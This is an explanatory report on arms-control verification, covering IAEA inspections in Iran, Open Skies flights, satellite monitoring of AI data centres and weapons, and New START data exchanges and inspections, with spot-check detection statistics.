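Analysts at the agency evaluate the state as a whole by comparing declarations, inspection results, satellite pictures, trade records and published science, and looking for inconsistencies. For example, a country might report a busy uranium mine but no exports and no plant that could use the ore. This method can reveal a contradiction between two sources even when each looks unremarkable alone, but not a programme that the state has kept entirely out of all the sources.

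### Natanz

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. It is still disputed whether the group discovered this itself or learned it from a foreign intelligence service. Independent analysts then studied satellite pictures of Natanz and concluded that the site was probably a centrifuge plant.

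IAEA officials who visited in February 2003 saw a pilot plant close to completion, with more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuges in place, and underground halls intended for more than 50,000. Iran still followed the 180-day rule at the time, so it could argue that it was not yet required to report the plant.

The agency therefore concentrated on whether Iran had already tested centrifuges with uranium, which it would have had to report. Iran said it had not. Inspectors asked to take swipe samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, but Iran delayed them for months and substantially renovated the building before letting them do so in August 2003. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas between 1999 and 2002, and in November the agency reported that the centrifuge programme was 18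 years old.

Some of the particles were highly enriched, which suggested that Iran might have been making material close to bomb grade. Iran said they had come in on imported parts. The agency compared them with samples from Pakistan, the source of the designs and many components, and found in 2005 that the evidence mostly supported Iran's explanation. The particles had exposed a false statement about the tests, but without the comparison they would also have supported a much more serious accusation that was probably wrong.

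### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors later gained much closer access under a 2015 agreement, in which Iran accepted extra monitoring and limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. They lost that access in stages after the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018.

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, the modified Code 3.1 and the extra monitoring. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the agreement. According to the agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges and their main parts as a result, and will not be able to restore it. The agency therefore cannot tell how many centrifuges Iran has made since then.

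Inspectors could still measure the uranium. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it the next day. On 13 June Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency halted its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law.

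The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the strikes began. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent usual in weapons. This more enriched material contained up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that counts as a significant quantity. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the material would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

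Inspectors had a good account of the uranium. They had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg and estimated the remaining 8 kg largely from how the plants had been running. But at the bombed sites they lost their seals, cameras and repeat visits all at once, so they lost continuity of knowledge about the material.

Inspectors regained some access for a time. A September 2025 agreement in Cairo set out procedures for inspections, but Iran declared it void in November after the IAEA's board passed a resolution critical of Iran. Between the summer of 2025 and February 2026, inspectors visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material, but Iran did not let them into any of the damaged facilities.

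Satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, as well as activity at the bombed enrichment sites. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) states that the agency could not confirm the purpose of the activity at those sites without access. New American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped again.

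By November 2026 inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. In September the agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In its report of 13 November, the agency repeated that it could not rule out diversion and still could not verify the location or condition of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* quotes Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, describing a "widespread impression" in June that the stockpile had stayed near Isfahan.

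Iran has declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but inspectors have never found out exactly where it is. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency also doesn't know whether the plant contains nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels.

Iran and the Western powers disagree about why access has stopped. In September, Britain, France, Germany and the United States said that no technical or safety reason prevented inspections and that a state may never suspend its safeguards obligations (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). They pressed Iran again at the IAEA board meeting of 19 November and accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran replies that it cannot discuss monitoring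 while it is under threat of attack. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

The four governments have the stronger legal case, but Iran's fear has some basis. Inspectors need to know where sensitive material is, and an attacker would want the same information. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings. The United States has also offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran complained that the money might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi promised to try to protect confidential information.

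If inspectors return, they will be able to account for the uranium more easily than the centrifuges, because they have a June 2025 figure for the uranium to compare with. Even so, a shortfall of 40 kg could mean that the material was under rubble, that bombs had scattered it, or that somebody had taken it to an undeclared site.

### Who found the hidden sites?

In the best-known cases, the first strong lead seldom came from the IAEA. The durations below are approximate because they depend on which date one takes as a programme's start.

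| Hidden activity | How it came to light | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | Inspections after the 1991 war, helped by intelligence and later a defector | About 10 years |
| North Korea's extra plutonium separation | The IAEA's own samples, 1992 | About 3 years |
| Iran's centrifuge programme, including Natanz | An exile group, 2002 | About 17 years for the programme, 2 for the site |
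| Libya's weapons programme | Libya's own admission after secret talks with Britain and the United States, 2003 | Decades, on and off |
| Syria's reactor | Israeli intelligence, before Israel bombed it in 2007 | About 6 years |
| Iran's second enrichment plant, at Fordow | American, British and French intelligence, 2009 | 2 to 3 years |

North Korea is the clearest success for inspectors. It claimed to have separated plutonium only once, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. American satellite pictures then helped to identify two places where waste from the separation might be, and North Korea refused to let inspectors visit them.

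Inspectors have been much better at working out what a site was for, once somebody had pointed it out, than at finding it themselves. At Kalaye Electric they disproved the official story even though the building had just been renovated. In Syria they found processed uranium in the soil at the bombed site, although Syria had cleared the ruins, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

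The table can't show how often inspectors miss undeclared programmes, because it lists only those that came to light. Its cases also mostly test the older system, since none of these states had the Additional Protocol in force when the activity was discovered. That partly explains why Baker found no known major failure in the strongest widely used systems. But a state that intends to cheat can refuse the protocol, as North Korea and Syria did, or apply it for a while and then stop, as Iran did in 2006 and again in 2021.

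## What did Open Skies flights show, and what can satellites show now?

The IAEA usually needs a lead before its inspectors can visit an undeclared site. Members of the Open Skies Treaty could photograph any part of another member's territory from the air without one, as long as they gave notice and used cameras no sharper than the treaty allowed.

President Eisenhower proposed flights of this kind in 1955, and the Soviet Union rejected them as spying. George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and NATO and Warsaw Pact states began negotiating in 1990. Governments signed the treaty in March 1992, but it did not take effect until January 2002.

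### One flight, from notice to film

The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* describes the rules Norway would have had to follow to photograph a tank base in western Russia in 2015.

Norway first needed a flight allotted to it in the year's quotas. A member's passive quota was the number of flights it had to accept, and its active quota was the number it could make over others. The active quota could not be larger than the passive one. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together, while Portugal had to accept two. No member could claim more than half of another's passive quota. Several members could share an aircraft, though, and Russia would then count the trip as one flight.

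Norway had to notify Russia at least 72 hours before arriving. Russia had 24 hours to reply and to say whether the Norwegians could bring their own aircraft or had to use a Russian one. In either case, the aircraft and its sensors had already passed certification, a check that the cameras' resolution was no sharper than the treaty permitted.

The Norwegians handed over their flight plan at least 24 hours before take-off. Russia had four hours to review it and could ask for changes only for safety or logistical reasons. If the two sides did not agree within eight hours of Russia receiving the plan, the flight might not go ahead.

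Russian officials flew on the aircraft with the Norwegian team, and the mission normally had to end within 96 hours of the team's arrival. Russia then received a copy of everything the sensors had recorded. Every other treaty member got a report and could buy the images.

Russia therefore had three days' warning of the visit, but perhaps only one day's of the route. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020) points out that this was still enough time to suspend a sensitive exercise. It was presumably also enough to drive a new vehicle into a shed. Nobody could move a factory or a half-built base in three days, so the flights were better suited to observing large, fixed sites.

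### Why the cameras stopped at 30 centimetres

Open Skies cameras could have a ground resolution as fine as 30 cm. Ground resolution is the smallest distance at which two neighbouring objects still appear separate, according to the treaty text published by the Government of Canada.

Peter Jones (2021), in *Making a Better Treaty on Open Skies*, traces this figure to a compromise. NATO countries wanted to use any sensor they liked and photograph anything. The Soviet delegation wanted very primitive sensors and a narrow military purpose. The negotiators settled on sensors that every member could buy commercially, so that richer states would have no advantage. They set the resolution so that analysts could tell a tank from a truck in the images.

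A picture at 30 cm resolution is roughly a grid of 30 cm squares. A vehicle 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers about 270 of them, enough to show whether it has a turret or a cargo bed. A standing person or a human-sized robot would cover only a few.

The negotiators wanted the tank-and-truck test to work day and night and in all weather, but the other sensors probably fell short of that. According to the Congressional Research Service, the infrared scanners could resolve 50 cm, but the radar, which works through cloud, could resolve only 3 metres. The same vehicle covers about three 3-metre squares, so on a cloudy day the aircraft might detect vehicles but be unable to identify them.

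As for industry, the cameras could record plants, roads, airports and railway lines, but not sensitive details of things like electronic equipment.

### What the flights achieved

Members of the Open Skies Treaty had made about 1,500 flights by October 2019, most of them without controversy. The United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States.

The best-known flights took place in 2014, when Ukraine invited other members to fly over its territory and monitor activity near the Russian border. The treaty allowed such flights outside its quotas if the country being overflown consented. Joe Biden, then vice-president, later claimed that the images had helped disprove Russian disinformation. Members also used their aircraft for civilian purposes, as Germany did to assess flood damage.

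Defenders of the Open Skies Treaty say it mainly reassured governments and gave them evidence they could show to one another. They don't claim that it uncovered secret weapons programmes, which was never likely because observed countries got three days' notice.

### Why the United States and Russia left

The two longest disputes were about where aircraft could fly. One concerned Kaliningrad, a small, heavily militarised part of Russia between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 a Polish flight went back and forth over it and disrupted civilian air traffic. Russia then limited flights there to 500 km, which other members regarded as a breach of the treaty. The United States retaliated by limiting Russian flights over Hawaii.

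The other dispute concerned Georgia. The treaty forbids flights within 10 km of the border of a country that is not a member. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognised two Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states and then applied the 10 km rule along its border with them. Members that accepted this would have been treating the regions as countries. Georgia banned Russian flights from 2012.

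In 2018 this quarrel prevented members from agreeing on the year's quotas, and no regular flights took place, according to Ian Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*. The Congressional Research Service attributes delays that year to an American refusal to approve Russia's new digital cameras. In either case, a disagreement between a few members stopped flights for everyone because the treaty's commission worked by consensus.

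The Trump administration announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and the country left that November. The administration cited Russia's restrictions on flights and accused Russia of using its images to target critical infrastructure in America. The State Department had complained about Russian compliance for years but first formally found a violation in its 2018 report. By February 2020, Russia had let a joint American, Estonian and Lithuanian flight cover 505 km over Kaliningrad, which suggests it might have dropped its limit on flight distance there.

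Jones dismisses the complaint about infrastructure because American negotiators had themselves insisted on the right to photograph anything. He is right about the rules, but a legal flight can still help an adversary. Some American military and intelligence officials had warned that better cameras could make up for weaknesses in Russia's satellites.

Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass images to the United States and that Russian flights over American bases in Europe could continue. The members thought the treaty already covered both points and were reluctant to give further guarantees. Russia announced in January 2021 that it would leave, and left that December. The Arms Control Association counted 32 remaining members. They can still fly over one another, but not over the United States or Russia, which have the largest nuclear arsenals.

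### Did satellites make the flights redundant?

The treaty's critics have a good case on image sharpness. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) notes that commercial satellites already offered images at 25 cm resolution, slightly sharper than the aircraft could take. Companies now advertise software-enhanced images as equivalent to 15 cm. Even in 1992, most analysts expected the United States to learn little from the flights that it could not learn from its own satellites.

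Defenders reply that the flights had other advantages. An aircraft can fly below cloud and linger over an area, while most satellites pass on fixed orbits. American intelligence agencies may know something from a secret satellite but be unable to prove it in public without revealing what the satellite can do. Open Skies images did not carry that risk, and the observed country could hardly call them fakes because it had officials on the aircraft and its own copy of the data. Small states with no satellites could also collect their own images.

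Commercial satellites have weakened several of these arguments. Their images are unclassified, so a government can publish them. Radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud. A small state can buy images for roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The argument about satellites' fixed orbits was never very strong, since a host with 72 hours' notice of a flight also knew when to hide things.

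Satellites can now supply most of the information that Open Skies flights collected, but the joint procedure, which helped states agree on that information, is harder to replace. When a government buys an image from a company, the accused state has had no part in taking it and can dispute where it came from or what it shows. Open Skies also made military officers from rival countries work together regularly, which buying satellite images does not.

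### What a picture of a factory shows

Overhead images are best at showing construction. An analyst with a series of them can see land cleared, foundations laid, steel put up and a roof added. Once the roof is on, changes become smaller and the building hides most of the work.

For example, the company Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the "steel structures" of a new data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this with a satellite image from 3 April, in which parts of the site had no foundations. The steel did not appear to be nearly complete until August. Khazna may have meant something different by the phrase, but its original promise that the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025 was also far too optimistic.

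Images can also show whether a site complies with a limit. The AI company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35, and after public complaints the company began removing the extra ones. By July it had approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. This is a nearly ideal case for overhead monitoring, because the turbines stood outdoors and the permit gave a number to compare them with.

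Most questions about a plant are harder to answer than this. The table lists the main clues analysts use at large data centres and some ways each can mislead.

| Visible sign | What it suggests | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations, steel and roof | Stage of construction, and sometimes the layout inside | Plans can change before the building opens |
| Substations and power lines | Roughly how much electricity the site can draw | The equipment may serve a neighbour, stand indoors or use buried cables |
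| Turbines and generators | Main or backup power | The main power plant may be elsewhere |
| Cooling units and fans | How much heat the computers produce | Some designs have no obvious outdoor units |
| Cars and lorries | People are working at the site | Traffic shows little about the work |

None of these signs shows which chips are inside or who is using them. Even a very large data centre can look enough like a warehouse that analysts may miss it without a tip.

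Ordinary factories would be even harder to monitor by satellite. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment is a rough guide to its output. The rooftop equipment of a plant that assembles machines gives no such guide. Satellites could measure a robot plant's floor space, but if two plants had the same floor space and power supply, one could be making warehouse robots and the other armed ones. Images also cannot show who ordered the goods.

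### Epoch AI's count of data centres

The research organisation Epoch AI has publicly tested what outsiders can learn from these clues. In November 2025 it launched a database of large AI data centres that combines satellite images with permits, company statements and news reports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presents the database as a way to make an opaque building boom visible.

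Epoch's first step is to find the sites, usually starting from a tip. A newspaper reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, so the researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They then compared the buildings they found with a known Amazon site in Indiana. They found some sites by accident. While looking for one of Meta's data centres in Ohio, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

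Next they estimate the power of the computers from the cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the calculation:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

"IT power" is the electricity the computing equipment can draw. The overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch estimates each unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

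At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Epoch can estimate how many chips a site holds from its IT power. Servers also contain memory, networking and other parts, and Epoch assumes by default that these raise the power needed per chip by a factor of 1.74. If a chip alone draws 1 kilowatt, a site with 174 MW of IT power could run about 100,000 of them. Epoch often has to infer the type of chip from what the owner has been buying, which adds further error.

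#### How accurate is it?

Epoch thinks its estimate of a site's IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. For an estimate of 170 MW, the true value could therefore be anywhere from about 120 to 240 MW. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of it. The researchers had partly tuned the model to those same figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than a comparison with independent figures would be.

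The model can also fail badly if somebody misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers applied their formula for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. The unrealistic result made this mistake easy to spot, but a smaller error might have gone unnoticed.

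Combining several sources gives better estimates. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

Epoch AI has less evidence to work with in China. *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW, with computing capacity equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The evidence includes satellite images and company disclosures, but the page lists no permits. In August 2026 Epoch AI judged that one building there was operating. It based this partly on coloured smears over some of the cooling fans in the image, a sign that they were turning, though this shows only that the building needed cooling.

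#### How much does it miss?

In November 2026 Epoch AI's database listed 99 data centres with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other equipment. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1.246 GW of IT power. Epoch estimated that the database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 per cent.

Epoch concentrates on large and recent sites, and many smaller data centres could add up to a lot of computing, so the gap does not mean that companies have hidden half the world's AI chips. Most of these companies have no treaty to evade, and several advertise what they are building. But a state that wanted to hide a site could keep it out of the news, withhold the permits and put the cooling indoors.

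Epoch can estimate how much it has missed because it has a separate estimate of how many AI chips companies have sold. Without that total, it could not tell whether its list of 99 sites was nearly complete. More satellite pictures alone would not solve the completeness problem.

### Showing weapons to satellites

So far the monitored party has done nothing to make satellite monitoring easier. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes that it should. The report, which the Federation of American Scientists published three months before New START expired, examines how the United States and Russia could check each other's nuclear forces when Russia will not accept inspectors on its bases.

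Under a proposal called "cooperative technical means", each state would leave the other side's satellites alone and also display its weapons to them.

The inspecting side would choose a missile silo and a time window, and the host would open the silo door while a satellite passed over. Bombers would carry painted codes large enough for a satellite to read, so analysts could follow individual aircraft from base to base. To show the number of warheads, the host would take the cover off a missile's front section and expose the re-entry vehicles, the cone-shaped objects that carry warheads back through the atmosphere.

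Satellite images could show how many cones a missile had, but not whether each contained a warhead or was a decoy. A missile with four cones would therefore carry at most four warheads, and the host would gain little by pretending that a decoy was real.

Morić and Korda suggest covering the access roads to storage sites with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them. Radar satellites can compare two passes over the same ground and detect very small changes, including tyre tracks, so they could show that a lorry had used the road between passes without capturing the lorry itself.

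Loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, by one estimate. Satellite orbits are predictable, so a country could try to cheat by loading a missile between passes. To catch this, the inspecting side would need images more often than every 12 hours. Simulations suggest that commercial satellites can provide them.

The proposal has clear weaknesses and acknowledges most of them. In one commercial image of a submarine with its hatches open, it was unclear whether five bumps were missile canisters or protective water seals. American military satellites can show much finer detail, at a resolution of 10 cm or better, as President Trump revealed in 2019 by posting a classified picture. But a government that relied on such images would again struggle to publish its evidence. A host could also put an inflatable dummy in a silo, or cover a real missile to make the silo look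 empty. Satellites would probably miss the movement of a few warheads.

Morić and Korda argue that large-scale cheating would still be hard to hide, and some evidence supports them. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the State Department was confident that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. They also claim that satellites could provide the same mutual transparency as New START, but this is hard to reconcile with their admission that detection would at first be less likely than with inspectors.

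Satellite monitoring also depends on weapons being kept at recognisable sites. A missile silo needs a deep hole, special cranes and a distinctive layout, and analysts outside government found hundreds of new ones in China within two months in 2021. Warhead stores have bunkers and several rings of fencing. A state could agree to line up its armed robots for a satellite, and the pictures might confirm its declared number, but they would not reveal a second batch in an ordinary warehouse.

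## What did New START's data exchanges and inspections establish?

Satellites can count missile silos, but they rarely show how many warheads each missile carries. Under New START, which ran from 2011 to 2026, the United States and Russia gave each other a list of their long-range nuclear weapons, with a serial number for every missile and bomber. Each country could then send inspectors to check the other's list.

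### The limits and the counting rules

The American government set out the treaty's limits in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Each side could have no more than:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not

A launcher is the silo, vehicle or submarine tube that fires a missile. A missile counted as deployed when it was in a launcher, with a few exceptions, such as test launchers.

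Negotiators added the limit of 800 to prevent "breakout", a rapid expansion beyond the other two limits. The limit meant that a state with the full 700 loaded launchers could keep only 100 empty ones. Otherwise it could have kept 500, for example, and complied with the treaty until it loaded them. Both sides met all three limits by the February 2018 deadline, as Liang and Kimball (2026) record in *New START on the Brink*.

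The rules for counting warheads determined what inspectors had to do. Under the earlier START treaty of 1991, each type of missile was assigned a fixed number of warheads. If that number was ten, 50 missiles counted as 500 warheads, even if the country that owned them had removed half the warheads. Analysts could check the total by counting launchers, but the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* points out that it was only an upper limit on the actual number of warheads.

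New START counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each missile instead of assigning a set number to each missile type. This was more accurate, but inspectors had to look under the missile's nose cone to check the count. Each re-entry vehicle counted as one warhead even if it carried a conventional weapon, so inspectors did not need to prove that it was nuclear.

Bombers needed a different rule because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on them, so a count of the weapons on board would have been zero. The negotiators agreed to count each deployed bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that the United States has up to 800 weapons available for its bombers, so a country's official total could be well below the number of weapons it could use within weeks.

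### Lists, notices and visits

Every six months, each side gave the other a full database of the numbers, types and locations of its weapons covered by the treaty. Between these exchanges, each side notified the other of every relevant change, such as the removal of a missile from a silo. The United States notified Russia whenever a heavy bomber left the country for more than 24 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

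Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, a serial number that linked it to its entry in the records. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Up to ten were "Type One", at bases with deployed weapons. The other eight were "Type Two", at places that held only non-deployed weapons, such as storage and repair sites.

Notifications kept the database from going out of date within days, and inspections provided evidence that the database and notifications were accurate. Inspectors could visit only a few sites a year, so each side also relied on its satellites to watch the rest, and the treaty barred each from interfering with the other's satellites.

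### Following one missile

Under New START, a Russian solid-fuelled missile stored and moved in a sealed launch canister did not count while it was still inside the factory. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* notes that New START had no permanent monitoring at missile plants. Under the 1991 START treaty, American inspectors had watched the gates of the Russian plant at Votkinsk.

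Russia has to notify the United States 48 hours before a missile leaves the plant, so American analysts know when and where to point their satellites. Once the missile leaves, it is subject to the treaty and its identifier goes into the records.

The canister now counts as containing a missile until Russia launches the missile or removes it for elimination. Inspectors therefore don't have to open the canister, and Russia cannot explain away an extra one by saying it is empty.

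A missile moved to a depot does not count towards any of the three limits, because the limit of 800 covers launchers and bombers but not spare missiles. It is still listed in the database, and a Type Two inspection team can check that it is where Russia says it is.

Russia then loads the missile, with three warheads, into an empty silo. Both the missile and the silo become deployed, and Russia has five days to report the change. Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* gives Russia's totals for March 2022, which would change as follows:

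| What counted | Before loading | After loading |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 526 | 527 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,474 | 1,477 |
| All launchers and bombers | 761 | 761 |

The last figure stays the same because it already included the empty silo.

Later, an American team arrives at the base for a Type One inspection. Russian officers tell the team how many warheads are on each deployed missile there, and the Americans then choose one to examine. The order matters because Russia has to commit to a number for every missile before it knows which one the Americans will check.

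The host exposes the front of the chosen missile. It can cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, but each must have its own cover so that inspectors can count them. If Russia has declared three warheads and the inspectors see four covered objects, Russia might say that the fourth is a decoy or ballast. The inspectors can then use a radiation detector to confirm that it is not nuclear.

Inspectors can also check the missile's identifier against the database. A missile that Russia had never declared would carry either a number that isn't in the database or a copy of a declared missile's number. A copied number would work better, but it would fail if Americans saw the same number in two places. The identifiers therefore made it risky to bring an undeclared missile anywhere inspectors might go, but they could not reveal one that stayed hidden.

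When Russia takes the missile out for maintenance, it sends another notification, and the deployed totals fall again. If it destroys the missile, it reports that too.

### How likely were inspectors to catch a false entry?

Examining ten a year, inspectors would have needed more than 50 years to check each of Russia's 526 deployed missiles and bombers once. They relied instead on spot checks, which can be effective against widespread cheating.

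Suppose that a share *f* of the entries in a declaration is false. An entry picked at random is then true with probability 1 − *f*. If inspectors pick *n* entries at random, the chance that all of them are true is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of catching at least one false entry is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 10 per cent of the entries are false and inspectors make 18 checks, the chance that every check misses is 0.9^18, or about 15 per cent. Inspectors therefore have about an 85 per cent chance of catching at least one false entry. The table covers other cases.

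| Share of entries that are false | 10 checks | 18 checks | 54 checks (three years at 18 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 17% | 42% |
| 5% | 40% | 60% | 94% |
| 10% | 65% | 85% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 89% | 98% | Over 99% |

Spot checks are much weaker against small-scale cheating. If only 1 per cent of the entries were false, inspectors would need 299 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. At 18 checks a year, that would take more than 16 years.

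The length of the list hardly matters if the share of false entries stays the same, but a fixed number of false entries is much easier to hide in a longer list. Eighteen checks have the 85 per cent chance given above of finding at least one false entry when 50 of 500 are false, but less than a 2 per cent chance when 50 of 50,000 are.

Real inspections differed from this model in several ways, some of which made detection less likely. Only Type One teams counted warheads, and some of their ten visits were to bomber bases, so the column for ten checks is a better guide to warhead counts than the one for 18. The formula also assumes that an inspector who picks a false entry always notices the error. If inspectors noticed only half the time, the 85 per cent chance would fall to 60 per cent.

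Other differences helped the inspectors. They could choose bases where satellite pictures or other intelligence had raised a question, instead of choosing at random. They could also check many database entries in one visit, because they could compare the weapons at a base with those records as well as count the warheads on one missile.

New START inspectors could sample only the missiles that Russia had declared. If Russia had hidden 30 missiles at an undeclared site and reported everything else truthfully, its declaration would have contained no false entries for inspectors to find. The treaty had the same completeness problem as nuclear safeguards, although satellites could at least reveal undeclared silos.

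Inspectors never counted all 1,550 warheads. They counted the warheads on a few missiles each year and used the results to judge whether the rest of the declared list was reliable. If one missile carried four warheads instead of the declared three, that might have been a clerical mistake, and the total could still have been within the limit. Several discrepancies in the same direction would have been much harder to excuse.

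### The record

Each side used all 18 of its inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. In the treaty's first year the two countries also exchanged about 1,800 notifications. The United States showed Russian inspectors its B-2A stealth bomber and held an exhibition to demonstrate that its B-1B bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons.

Under New START, the United States and Russia carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Each country could make 18 inspections a year, for a combined 324 in the nine years before inspections stopped, so they seem to have used nearly all of their allowance. Inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, when relations were already poor.

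Austin Long, a former Pentagon official interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), says the inspections helped American intelligence agencies understand Russia's forces and helped Russia understand America's. Satellite analysts could compare their estimates with what inspectors had seen, which presumably improved their judgement of bases that nobody had visited.

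The two sides still had disputes. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiating team, told CFR that disagreements were inevitable however detailed the treaty was. The drafters had even specified that inspectors could bring two rolls of adhesive tape. A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, had to meet at least twice a year to deal with such problems.

One long dispute concerned weapons that the United States had converted rather than destroyed. It had disabled four launch tubes on each of its missile submarines and converted some B-52 bombers to non-nuclear roles so that they would no longer count toward the treaty's limits. Russia complained that it could not confirm that the changes were irreversible.

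Later events gave Russia's complaint some support. In July 2025 an American law provided $62 million for work on reopening the submarine tubes, to begin after the treaty expired. The Federation of American Scientists expects reopening them to take several months, if not years, so the earlier conversions delayed any expansion but did not permanently remove the capacity.

The commission never fully settled this argument, but inspections continued. Under Open Skies, by contrast, a dispute among a few members stopped regular flights for a year. New START's commission could keep a technical disagreement from halting everything else, as long as both governments wanted the treaty to work.

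### What the treaty did not cover

The limit of 1,550 did not apply to warheads in storage. Both countries had missiles that carried fewer warheads than they could hold, and both had warheads in reserve. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many more each could deploy:

| Force | Possible increase in deployed warheads |
|---|---|
| American land-based missiles | Up to 400 |
| American submarines | About 400 to 500 in practice |
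| American bombers | Up to 800 weapons available |
| Russian land-based missiles | About 400 |
| Russian submarines | 200 to 300, perhaps more later |
| Russian bombers | Hundreds |

The United States and Russia could at most nearly double their deployed arsenals, though the Federation of American Scientists thinks this highly unlikely. Adding warheads to American submarines would take many months because each submarine has to return to port, but the United States could load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. Under the treaty, each bomber counted as one warhead, so this fastest way to enlarge the deployed force would barely have changed the official total.

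New START also left out shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under-secretary for arms control, called this an "intolerable disadvantage", as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. American officials had worried since at least 2019 about new kinds of Russian long-range weapon that would not count under the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

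The treaty also did not limit the capacity to build more weapons. It counted a missile only once it had left the factory, and it did not cap the size of factories or the number of spare missiles they could make. The limit on launchers made spare missiles less useful, but inspectors had no right to monitor production inside the plant. An agreement modelled on New START could therefore establish how many armed robots a state had deployed without showing how quickly it could make thousands more.

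### How verification stopped

Both governments agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19. The inspections never resumed, although the two presidents extended the treaty in February 2021 for five years, the maximum it allowed.

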